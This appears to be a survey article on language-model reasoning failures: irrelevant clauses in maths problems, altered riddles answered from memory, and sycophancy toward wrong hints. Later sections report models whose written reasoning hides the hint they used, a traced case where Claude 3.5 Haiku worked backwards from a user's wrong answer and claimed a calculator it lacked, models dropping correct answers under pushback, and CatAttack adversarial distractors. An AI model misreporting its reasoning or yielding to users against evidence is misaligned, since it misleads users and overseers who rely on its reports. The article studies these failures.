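Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and they conclude that current models aren't capable of it. They hypothesize that models match a problem to similar ones in their training data and copy the steps. Textbook problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need, so a model trained on them will turn each statement into an operation. For example, they often saw models treat any mention of a discount as a multiplication.

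Even o1-preview used an irrelevant detail in its calculation. One question gives the current prices of some school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The right total is \$291. The model took 10% off every price and answered \$261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

Another set in the same paper, GSM-P1, adds a clause that changes the answer, such as a further price cut for long phone calls. GPT-4o got 93.9% of these right and o1-mini 94.3%, almost the same as without the clause. So these models can use extra information when it is relevant, but they fail to ignore it when it isn't. The two sets aren't matched in wording, so this isn't quite the paired scoring used for the car wash question, but it points to the same weakness in selecting relevant information.

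### Sampling error

Some of the earliest criticism was statistical. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, deals mainly with the paper's other claim, that accuracy varies and falls when only the names and numbers change. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving each of $N$ problems, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{N p (1-p)}.$$

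With 100 problems and $p = 0.8$, the standard deviation is 4, so the model will usually score between 72 and 88 by chance alone. The variation that surprised Mirzadeh and colleagues is about what one would expect.

The new numbers also tend to be larger. In the toy problem, the original total was 62, but the template draws a total between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors, even if it always chose the right operations. Its score over the whole set fell by 5.9 points.

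*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) then reran 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Taking the size of the numbers into account removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They say that somebody who truly understands a problem should solve every renamed version of it, so chance shouldn't play a role. They concede that people sometimes slip too, but think this is very rare on problems this simple.

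None of this weakens the NoOp result much. Długosz and colleagues explicitly leave it out, and the drops are too large to be due to chance. Even if we very cautiously count all 50 versions of a problem as one observation, GPT-4o's drop is about six standard errors and o1-preview's is about three.

### Whether the clause is really irrelevant

A better objection is that the models may be reading the questions sensibly. The expectations Grice described make it obvious that the car is not already at the car wash, but here they give a reader reason to use the irrelevant sentence. People don't usually mention that five kiwis were small unless it matters, so a reader might guess that Oliver threw them away, or that the question is about kiwis fit for sale. The inflation question is more misleading, because the word "assuming" presents the irrelevant fact as an instruction.

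*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection. Apple never released its NoOp questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 problems. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy on these problems as models had in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, the three models lost between zero and two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

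GPT-4o's result is the most interesting because the test used the version that was current when Apple's paper came out. That version lost 32 points in 2024 but almost nothing on the filtered questions, so the improvement must come from the choice of clauses rather than from better models.

However, the filter may have removed clauses that were not ambiguous. GPT-5.5 rejected one saying that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before. A person asked for today's total would probably ignore that price, though it is tempting to use. The clauses that passed include one about boys who have sisters in the group, which hardly anyone would be tempted to use in the calculation. If language models tend to mistake irrelevant facts for relevant ones, a model acting as judge will call those facts ambiguous and remove the very questions on which other models fail. Claude Opus 4.6, the second judge,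 kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two agreed on borderline cases only slightly more often than chance. With 117 questions, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points. Human judges, like those who checked the pairs in CORE-100, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that was plausible but had no effect on the answer (the NoOp clause). Qu and Gomes also wrote two control versions, one with the same number in a neutral description and one with no number. With a chain of thought, Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.0% of the plain problems, 94.1% with the clause that had no number, 89.8% with the neutral number, and 78.0% with the NoOp clause. The extra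 text therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, the number by about four more, and the clause's apparent relevance by another twelve.

This rules out the idea that any extra sentence confuses the model. The errors could still come from either a poor grasp of the problem or a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants, because both would make a relevant-looking clause more harmful. The choice of clause matters a lot. Gemma 2 9B lost 57 points on Apple's questions and 30 on Qu and Gomes's, although the studies also used different prompts.

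### People and irrelevant numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect a child who understands mathematics to do better or worse depending on the names in a problem. They didn't give the questions to any children or adults, so nobody knows how many people would subtract the five kiwis.

Children also make errors of this kind. Stella Baruk's *L'âge du capitaine* (1985) made famous a French test in which primary school pupils were given the numbers of sheep and goats on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most combined the numbers and gave an age. They may have assumed that a teacher's question must have an answer and that the numbers were there to be used. A language model trained on school problems could learn the same assumptions.

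In *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word Problems*, the psychologists Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995) compared good and poor solvers. They proposed that poor solvers pick out numbers and keywords and calculate with them, while good solvers build a mental model of the situation and plan from that. The first strategy is very close to what Apple's researchers say language models do. People who could picture a pile of kiwis also use it, so using it on a school problem doesn't prove that someone can't form a model of the situation.

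### Warnings and worked examples

Shi and colleagues reported that models did better on GSM-IC when the prompt told them to ignore irrelevant information. Such a warning should help if the models are just guessing at what the questioner wants.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried worked examples instead of a warning. In one condition, all eight examples came from other NoOp problems and showed solutions that ignored the irrelevant clause. This made no difference to Llama 3 8B, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In another condition, the eight examples were versions of the same problem without the clause, so the model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. Several models still didn't improve, while some that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a lot.

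The researchers take this as a sign of a deeper fault in the models' reasoning. But the second condition fits badly with the idea that models copy the steps of similar problems, because a model that copied the eight solutions in its prompt would have got the right answer. The models that failed must have changed the procedure in response to the new clause, as a person would who thought the clause was there for a reason. The first condition is harder to explain that way, since the examples made it fairly clear that such clauses are irrelevant.

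### Reasoning models

In Apple's results, o1-preview lost about half as much accuracy as GPT-4o, so training a model to reason at length seemed to help. But in 2025, CatAttack, by Rajeev and colleagues, raised the error rates of reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, by appending sentences unrelated to the problem, such as the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives. No sensible reader would think a fact about cats was part of a calculation, so the defence of the kiwi answers doesn't apply here. However, the researchers searched for sentences that caused errors and kept the ones that worked, so their results show what an attacker can achieve. A randomly chosen fact would probably cause fewer errors.

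*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) examines how longer reasoning affects models. Its tasks include simple counting questions surrounded by irrelevant details. Claude models became more distracted as their chains of thought grew, while OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractors better. A longer chain gives a model more chances both to notice that a detail is useless and to find a use for it anyway.

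*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found something similar with questions about images. Models trained to reason generally mentioned distracting objects more often than the models they were built from, and most of these mentions came in wrong answers. This correlation doesn't show that the mentions caused the errors, since a model that is already failing to solve a problem may mention more of what is in the image.

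*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics questions, with and without an irrelevant passage. When the passage was included, the share of responses whose reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others. The corrupted answers were as coherent as the good ones, so a reader couldn't easily identify them by their style.

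### More distractors, and more tempting ones

GSM-DC, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues (2025), varies the number of distractors in an arithmetic problem. Errors increase with the number of distractors and with the number of steps in the solution, according to the summary in Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*

Two other studies from November 2026 suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model and the type of distractor. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B fell from 96.5% to 80.0% on mathematics as the number of distractors rose from one to 50. The larger Qwen3-14B fell only from 92.5% to 91.0%, which is within the margin of error. Average accuracy on the mathematics task was 79.7% when the distractors were similar to the real problem and 87.8% when they were dissimilar.

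*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models on a four-step chain of if-then rules mixed with up to 128 irrelevant rules. Only some models got worse, and only when there were many irrelevant rules. The irrelevant rules used random labels that never appeared in the chain, so a model could discard them by checking whether the labels matched. One relevant-looking remark about five small kiwis seems much harder for models to ignore than dozens of these rules.

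### What current models still lose

How much an irrelevant clause still lowers the strongest models' scores depends on which questions count as fair. Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most two points on the filtered clauses in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* and far more on the unfiltered ones. Nobody seems to have published a NoOp test of a newer frontier model. The losses are clearer in open-weight models, though those Qu and Gomes tested date from 2024. Llama 3.3 70B lost 17 points on their NoOp clauses, Qwen 2.5 14B lost 16 and Gemma 2 9B lost 30.

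There is less evidence for languages other than English. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *BanglaMATH*, report that distracting information easily misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on school problems in Bangla, although both had scored at least 80% on the ordinary versions. In their standard prompt, they asked for the answer without any steps, which probably made the task harder.

### How the irrelevant number gets into the answer

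The wrong kiwi solutions contain a single bad step. o1-mini correctly worked out that Oliver picked 88 kiwis on Sunday, then wrote that it needed to subtract the five small ones. The rest of its arithmetic was correct but used the resulting 83.

Qu and Gomes investigated what happens inside the network before that step. Llama 3.3 70B processes text in 80 layers, each of which takes the activations from the previous one and updates them. Using probes on problems that the model had solved, they found four stages:

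1. By layer 22, details such as the names of people and objects were no longer readable at the position where the model gives its answer, although the arithmetic operations were.
2. By layer 36, the model had settled on a plan for which operations to use.
3. At layer 40, the particular numbers from the problem appeared.
4. In the remaining layers, the model computed the result.

Probes couldn't detect the second stage, because the same plan can take many equivalent forms. Qu and Gomes instead identified it by copying activations from one version of a problem into another that needed an extra operation, and checking at which layers this changed the outcome.

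They used the same method to locate the NoOp error. For problems that the model solved with the neutral clause but got wrong with the NoOp clause, they copied the activations for the question text from the neutral run into the NoOp run. Copying at layers up to 22 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had only a tenth of that effect. The error therefore arises while the model is choosing its operations, after it has set aside the story details and before it fills in the numbers.

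Qu and Gomes then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each wrong solution, they found the first sentence that used the irrelevant number and measured how the information each head carried from the NoOp clause affected the probability that the model would start that sentence. In the planning layers, 163 heads raised this probability and 134 lowered it. Doubling the output of those 134 heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers. Doubling the output of a similar number of randomly chosen heads from other layers corrected 19%, so some of the failures were easy to correct.

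The heads don't divide neatly into helpful and harmful ones. Doubling the 163 heads that favoured the bad sentence also corrected 33% of the errors. When Qu and Gomes switched off both groups on problems that the model normally solved, its accuracy fell to 2%. It was 98% when they switched off the same number of random heads. The model needs the same heads to plan a correct solution, so removing them wouldn't fix the distraction.

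These results count against the strongest version of Apple's claim, that the model simply matches the wording of a problem to a stored solution. Instead, the model discards the story, forms a plan and then inserts the numbers, and the irrelevant clause leads it to form the wrong plan. But the results don't show how the heads choose an operation within this procedure. The heads may well do it by pattern matching, such as subtracting whenever a sentence contains "but five of them", which would work on most school problems but fail on the one about kiwis.

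Jiang and colleagues found that even ordinary words can redirect a chain of thought. They removed one word at a time from the text before a prediction and noted when this changed the model's most likely next word. In one case, deleting "and" cut the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, making "significant" the most likely word at 12.1%. They then asked the model whether removing the word would make a difference. Depending on the test, Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31% to 80% of these words, and Gemma models for 11% to 46%.

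Many of these changes are probably harmless, since two words with nearly equal probability can swap places without altering the argument, but some affect the answer. From the prompt words that the model classed as unimportant, the researchers picked the one that most influenced the whole response. They blocked most of its direct effect and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose by up to 8.9 points on mathematics problems, with smaller gains in the larger models.

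## Well-known riddles with one detail changed

The kiwi problem was new to the models that got it wrong. Researchers have also altered riddles that models have probably seen many times and tested models on the altered versions.

For example, in the river-crossing puzzle a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only himself and one of the three. If he leaves the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage, the first will eat the second. He therefore takes the goat over, comes back, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, comes back and fetches the goat, which makes seven crossings. If the boat instead has three separate, secure compartments, he can load everything and cross once. A model that still answers "seven" has solved the original puzzle instead of the one in the prompt. The question has to ask for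 the smallest number of crossings, because otherwise the old plan would still be correct.

Some tests change a puzzle's answer but keep its difficulty about the same. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) does this by changing what one person says in puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Making the puzzle trivial is a better test of whether memory of the original interferes, because difficulty then can't explain a wrong answer.

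The usual explanation for errors on the variants is that models recall the original solution. If that is right, models should do well on the original riddles, their wrong answers to the variants should match the original answers, and they should make fewer errors on unfamiliar puzzles that are as easy as the variants.

### Cheryl's birthday and other early tests

One early test came from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024), in *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, gave GPT-4 a logic puzzle that went viral in 2015. Cheryl tells Albert the month of her birthday and Bernard the day. Both know that it is one of these dates:

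- 15, 16 or 19 May
- 17 or 18 June
- 14 or 16 July
- 14, 15 or 17 August

Albert says he doesn't know the birthday but is sure that Bernard doesn't either. Bernard says he now knows it, and Albert says he now does too.

The days 18 and 19 appear only once, so Bernard would have known the date immediately if Cheryl had told him either of them. Albert can rule this out only if his month is July or August. Bernard can then identify the date only if his day isn't 14, which leaves 16 July, 15 August and 17 August. Albert can tell which of these is right only if his month is July, so the answer is 16 July.

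GPT-4 solved the puzzle in all three runs. Perez-Cruz and Shin then changed the names and replaced the months with October, January, April and December, which makes the answer 16 April. GPT-4 was wrong in two of three runs, and both times it mentioned May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle. In the other run it gave the right date without a valid argument.

Six runs is a very small sample. Also, the new names were Jonnie, John and Jon, according to Perez-Cruz and Shin's online annex, and anyone might find those harder to tell apart. But similar names can't explain why GPT-4 mentioned May and June.

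In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of whole tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 14 + 27 is 42, because 4 + 7 makes one nine with two left over. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9. Across 11 tasks, models consistently did worse under the unfamiliar rules but still solved some problems. Their procedures seem to have been partly general and partly tied to the usual rules.

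McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader explanation in *Embers of Autoregression*. Training teaches a model to predict probable text, so they expected more errors when the task, the input or the correct answer is improbable, even if fixed rules determine the answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. The right answer to an altered riddle is also improbable, because the riddle's words are usually followed by the original solution. In a follow-up study, OpenAI's o1 did much better on rare tasks but was still more accurate when the answer was probable.

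Recall of a famous riddle can't explain every failure on an easy question. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers report that the best models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did badly on such questions. The models' answers to similar control questions suggested that they had no trouble reading the sentences or the numbers. The Alice question is closer to the car wash question, because the prompt doesn't state the fact that decides the answer.

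### PHANTOM RECALL

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, tested altered puzzles on a larger scale. They took 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 variants by changing constraints, numbers or other details so that the answer was different. They describe the models' accuracy on the originals as near-perfect. These are the results on the variants:

| Model | Correct (of 149) | Accuracy |
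|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% |
| Phi-4 | 48 | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 46 | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% |
| InternLM | 40 | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 22.1% |

The researchers treat o3 and GPT-4o as a comparison between "thinking" and "non-thinking" models. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved. Each pair consists of two different models, so the differences aren't necessarily due to thinking.

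Some of the errors look very much like recall. In a common riddle, a prisoner must choose between deadly rooms, and the safest one contains lions that haven't eaten for years and so must have starved to death. In the variant, the lions haven't eaten for three days. One response still chose the lions and claimed they would be dead or too weak to attack. That reason fits only the original riddle, even if the lions are somehow the least bad option in the variant.

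Other variants are less clear. In one, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question asks for the probability that any two collide. The researchers' answer is zero, because all the ants go the same way. In the original, each ant picks either direction at random. Only two of the eight combinations avoid a collision, so the probability is

$$1 - \frac{2}{8} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

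GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. In its explanation, one model interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is a reasonable reading of a muddled sentence.

To find out where solutions went wrong, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the steps in 50 solutions by the five open-weight models. About half the steps were sound, and 25–35% reached a wrong conclusion. The most common faults in the premises were insufficient evidence (24–27%), assumptions the puzzle didn't support (21–23%) and misreported clues (18–22%). However, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time, so the small differences between these categories don't mean much. The categories also don't record whether a wrong answer was the answer to the original riddle, so they don't show how many errors came from recall.

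The researchers then used a stricter prompt to tell the models to read each puzzle twice, work step by step, check the answer, and not use memorised solutions or unstated assumptions. All five open-weight models improved, by between 4.7 points (Llama 3.1) and 10.1 points (InternLM). Qwen, the best of them, still got only 56.4% right. The researchers refined the prompt by testing it on benchmark problems, so the gains may be smaller on new puzzles.

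### Testing the recall explanation

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on recall. The paper introduces 97 "unpuzzles", which are famous puzzles made trivial by small edits.

One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so their difference would be zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. None is a multiple of three, so none can reach zero, and the answer is no. In the unpuzzle there are 15 purple chameleons instead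 of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off, leaving every chameleon maroon.

o1 correctly answered "yes" to the unpuzzle but used the original's argument. It calculated that the rule about multiples of three no longer excluded an all-maroon island, and concluded that the chameleons could reach that state. This isn't a valid proof, because a state might pass that check and still be unreachable. But o1 wasn't just copying the old solution either, since it redid the calculation with the new numbers and changed the answer.

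Human annotators found that GPT-4o gave essentially the original solution, and a wrong answer, to 31 of the 97 unpuzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 20. These were about 40% of GPT-4o's errors and more than half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Many of the other wrong solutions also contained material from the original.

To test whether the wording was to blame, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting and the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a fan of a different one. The percentages of correct answers on these 64 puzzles include:

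| Model | Original | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this test did better in the new setting, as the recall explanation predicts. But recall doesn't seem to be the only problem, because even o3 missed a fifth of these supposedly obvious questions. Some of the remaining errors could still be due to recall, since a model might recognise the chameleon puzzle when it is retold with football fans.

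Remembering the original puzzle hurts models on an unpuzzle because the trick is gone. It helped in *SemEval-2024 Task 9* (2024), a competition on brainteasers, where the changed puzzles kept their trick. Models there did worse when a puzzle had a new setting than when it was only reworded, which at first looks like the opposite result.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, checked this link riddle by riddle. They wrote 30 pairs, each made up of an original riddle and an altered version. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, all without extended thinking, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions.

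The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is only a correlation, but the models were probably recalling the original's answer and giving it for both versions.

A model that remembers a riddle can still solve an altered version, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, more than any other model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86% of the altered riddles and Claude Opus 4.6 only 35%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one of the nine models that did well. GPT-5.4, for comparison, solved 43%.

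Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models don't evaluate a riddle's content to decide whether it needs a trick. That's too strong even for the average model. The models gave trick answers to 83% of the originals and 50% of the altered versions, so the altered detail influenced them, but often not enough to prevent a trick answer. The researchers consider the objection that it is rational to expect a trick if almost every riddle in the training data has one, and reply that the model would still be ignoring the content. But some of their altered riddles do invite a joke. For example, the expected answer to "What do you call a fly with wings?" is "a fly".

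The other eight models might do better with time to reason. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on classic probability puzzles and modified versions of them, and the models without an active chain of thought did worst. One puzzle was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. Several models still recommended switching in a version where switching was wrong.

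### When the meaning contradicts the grammar

A familiar expectation can cause errors even when there is no famous text to recall. For *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses, like the one in "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Half describe plausible events. The rest have the same structure, but with the verbs moved to the wrong nouns, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that worked out who did what from the grammar alone should do equally well on both kinds.

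Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally accurate on plausible and implausible sentences with one or two nested clauses. With six, their average accuracy was about nine percentage points lower on the implausible sentences. The abstract reports a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude alone, which is hard to reconcile with the average gap of about eight points in Claude's scores in the same paper.

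The effect was largest on simple questions about who did what. With six nested clauses, Claude answered 80.9% of these correctly for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones. Those figures rose to 94.6% and 91.9% with extended thinking, so Claude could follow the grammar when it used extended thinking. Thinking didn't eliminate every gap between plausible and implausible sentences, and sometimes a model's reasoning led it to the wrong answer. In one case, Gemini picked the wrong verb because that verb made more sense with a bicycle.

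Models don't always do better on plausible sentences. When asked about the consequences of an action, they answered 20.4% of questions correctly for implausible sentences and 14.8% for plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the models relied on a familiar association instead of the events in the sentence.

The researchers acknowledge that swapping the verbs also produces unusual combinations of words, which they argue are part of what makes a sentence implausible. The results therefore fit the account in *Embers of Autoregression*, in which improbable text causes errors whether or not the model has memorised a competing answer.

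A pilot study also tested 24 people on sentences with up to four nested clauses. Plausibility raised their scores at some levels of nesting and lowered them at another, but each score is based on only 18 answers, so the pilot can't establish that people and models differ.

### Similar mistakes in people

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, even if they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, after experiments Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. People rarely make the mistake when Nixon replaces Moses in the question, so the wrong name has to fit the story fairly well to go unnoticed.

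People's beliefs also affect how they reason. Many accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since cats also need water and aren't flowers. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that both people and models reasoned better when the content supported the correct inference. One of their tasks was to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, which people find difficult with arbitrary letters and numbers but much easier with a rule such as a minimum drinking age.

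Like the people who answer "two", a model that gives the old answer to an altered riddle may have the knowledge it needs.

But people make such mistakes less often than models do on average. Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 people with no time limit. People solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions, almost the reverse of the models' averages. They gave trick answers to 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only about 3% of the time, so not all language models have this weakness.

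However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had memorised many of the original riddles. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so most of the people had no remembered answer to mislead them. A fairer test would use people who know the originals well, as studies of the Moses question do.

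## Wrong hints, false premises and repeated false statements

With an altered riddle, the wrong answer comes from the model's memory of the original. A user can also supply a wrong answer, and researchers call it sycophancy when the model agrees despite the evidence.

### Asking with and without a hint

In the basic experiment, researchers ask a model every question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong suggestion. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* gives the example "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The researchers then count the questions that the model answers correctly without the suggestion but incorrectly with it. The two prompts are otherwise the same, so any difference beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the suggestion.

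In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning problem. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models argued for the wrong answer and hardly ever mentioned the suggestion. GPT-3, an older model, agreed with 4.8% to 26% of false statements, depending on the category, according to the University of Waterloo's *Cheriton researchers find that large language models validate misinformation*. Putting "I think" in front of a statement made GPT-3 more likely to agree with it.

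In 2025, Anthropic tested several kinds of hint on reasoning models. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39%. A wrong answer may therefore look like a failed attempt at reasoning when the model actually took it from the prompt. These percentages don't measure how often hints work.

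A model's tone also affects its accuracy. The warmth study compared models before and after extra training to sound warmer. Both versions made more errors when the user stated a wrong belief, and the warm versions' error rate on these prompts was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. But it was also 6.8 points higher when the user expressed no belief or emotion, so only about four of the 11 points look like extra sycophancy.

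### A calculation worked out backwards

Anthropic's researchers also traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as it followed a hint. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

A normal calculation would find the cosine first and then multiply it. The trace showed the model working in the opposite direction:

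1. It took the 4 from the user's hint.
2. It combined this with the fact that the next step would be to multiply by 5.
3. It divided 4 by 5, which gives 0.8.
4. It wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine.
5. It multiplied 0.8 by 5 and arrived at the user's answer.

In the model's written output, steps 4 and 5 look like an ordinary calculation. The first three steps appear only in the trace, which maps how patterns in the model's activations influence one another and the output. To check the trace, the researchers suppressed the patterns for dividing 4 by 5, and the model became less likely to write the 8 in 0.8. When they changed the number in the hint, the model produced a new chain of thought that ended at the new number.

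But when the problem was the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it answered 0.8 whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes reconsidered along the way. Given the cosine problem without a hint, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and apparently just guessed. So in the cosine problem, the hint replaced a guess rather than a sound calculation. The trace is good evidence that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model got its answer, but it isn't an example of a model ignoring information it had, and it doesn't show why the model used the hint.

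*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treat a chain of thought as a way of interpreting a model. It recommends checking such explanations against the model's internals, for example with interventions.

### How firmly a model holds its answer

The cosine and square root examples suggest that a hint has more effect when the model is less able to answer without it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues measured this in 13 small open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were versions of the same models further trained as assistants. The questions were multiple-choice, so the researchers could directly read the probability the model gave each answer letter.

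Let $r$ be the right answer and $w$ the wrong one that the user suggests. The model's lead before the hint is

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(r) - \log p_0(w),$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the hint. Yao and colleagues calculate the same gap with the hint in the prompt. The push is how much of the lead the hint removes:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_{\text{hint}}.$$

The model can switch to $w$ only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

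Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong answer 10%, so the right answer is eight times as likely. A hint suggesting the wrong answer changes these probabilities to 30% and 60%, making the right answer only half as likely as the wrong one. The hint has divided the odds by 16, and the model switches to the wrong answer. If the model had started at 98% and 0.5%, dividing the odds by 16 would have left the right answer about 12 times as likely as the wrong one, and the model would have appeared to resist the hint.

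Within each model, the push from the user's opinion differed by a factor of two or three at most between loosely and firmly held answers, while the right answer's initial lead differed much more. "I think the answer is B" made the models with further training abandon between 12% and 52% of their right answers, but only a few per cent of the fifth they held most firmly. A low rate of switching can therefore mean that a model was very sure of its answers to begin with, rather than that it gave the user's opinion little weight.

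Part of a hint's effect doesn't depend on the user's opinion. The researchers also tested the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't indicate whether B is correct. It had at least half the effect of a statement that a professor specialising in the topic said the answer was B, and in some models it had the full effect. Just mentioning a letter makes a model more likely to choose it, as one might expect from a system trained to continue text.

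The source of a claim matters too. Even the base models moved further towards a professor's answer than towards one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports a similar pattern in a medical study of 20 models, which trusted false claims more when they seemed to come from doctors than when they seemed to come from social media.

The results were different when the user objected to an answer the model had already given. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the models with further training abandoned 61% to 100% of their right answers. In several of them, firmness no longer made an answer much less likely to be abandoned. Every OLMo 2 model with further training gave up all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter.

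Base models reacted less to a reply that named no alternative, such as "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. The further-trained versions of these models dropped correct answers more often, whether they had first given them with low or high confidence. All these measurements come from the first letter of the answer, so they don't show what the models would do if they reasoned first.

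### Pushback on current models

Older commercial models also changed their answers easily when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chen and Lee, 2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of hard knowledge questions was 27% after sustained misleading persuasion.

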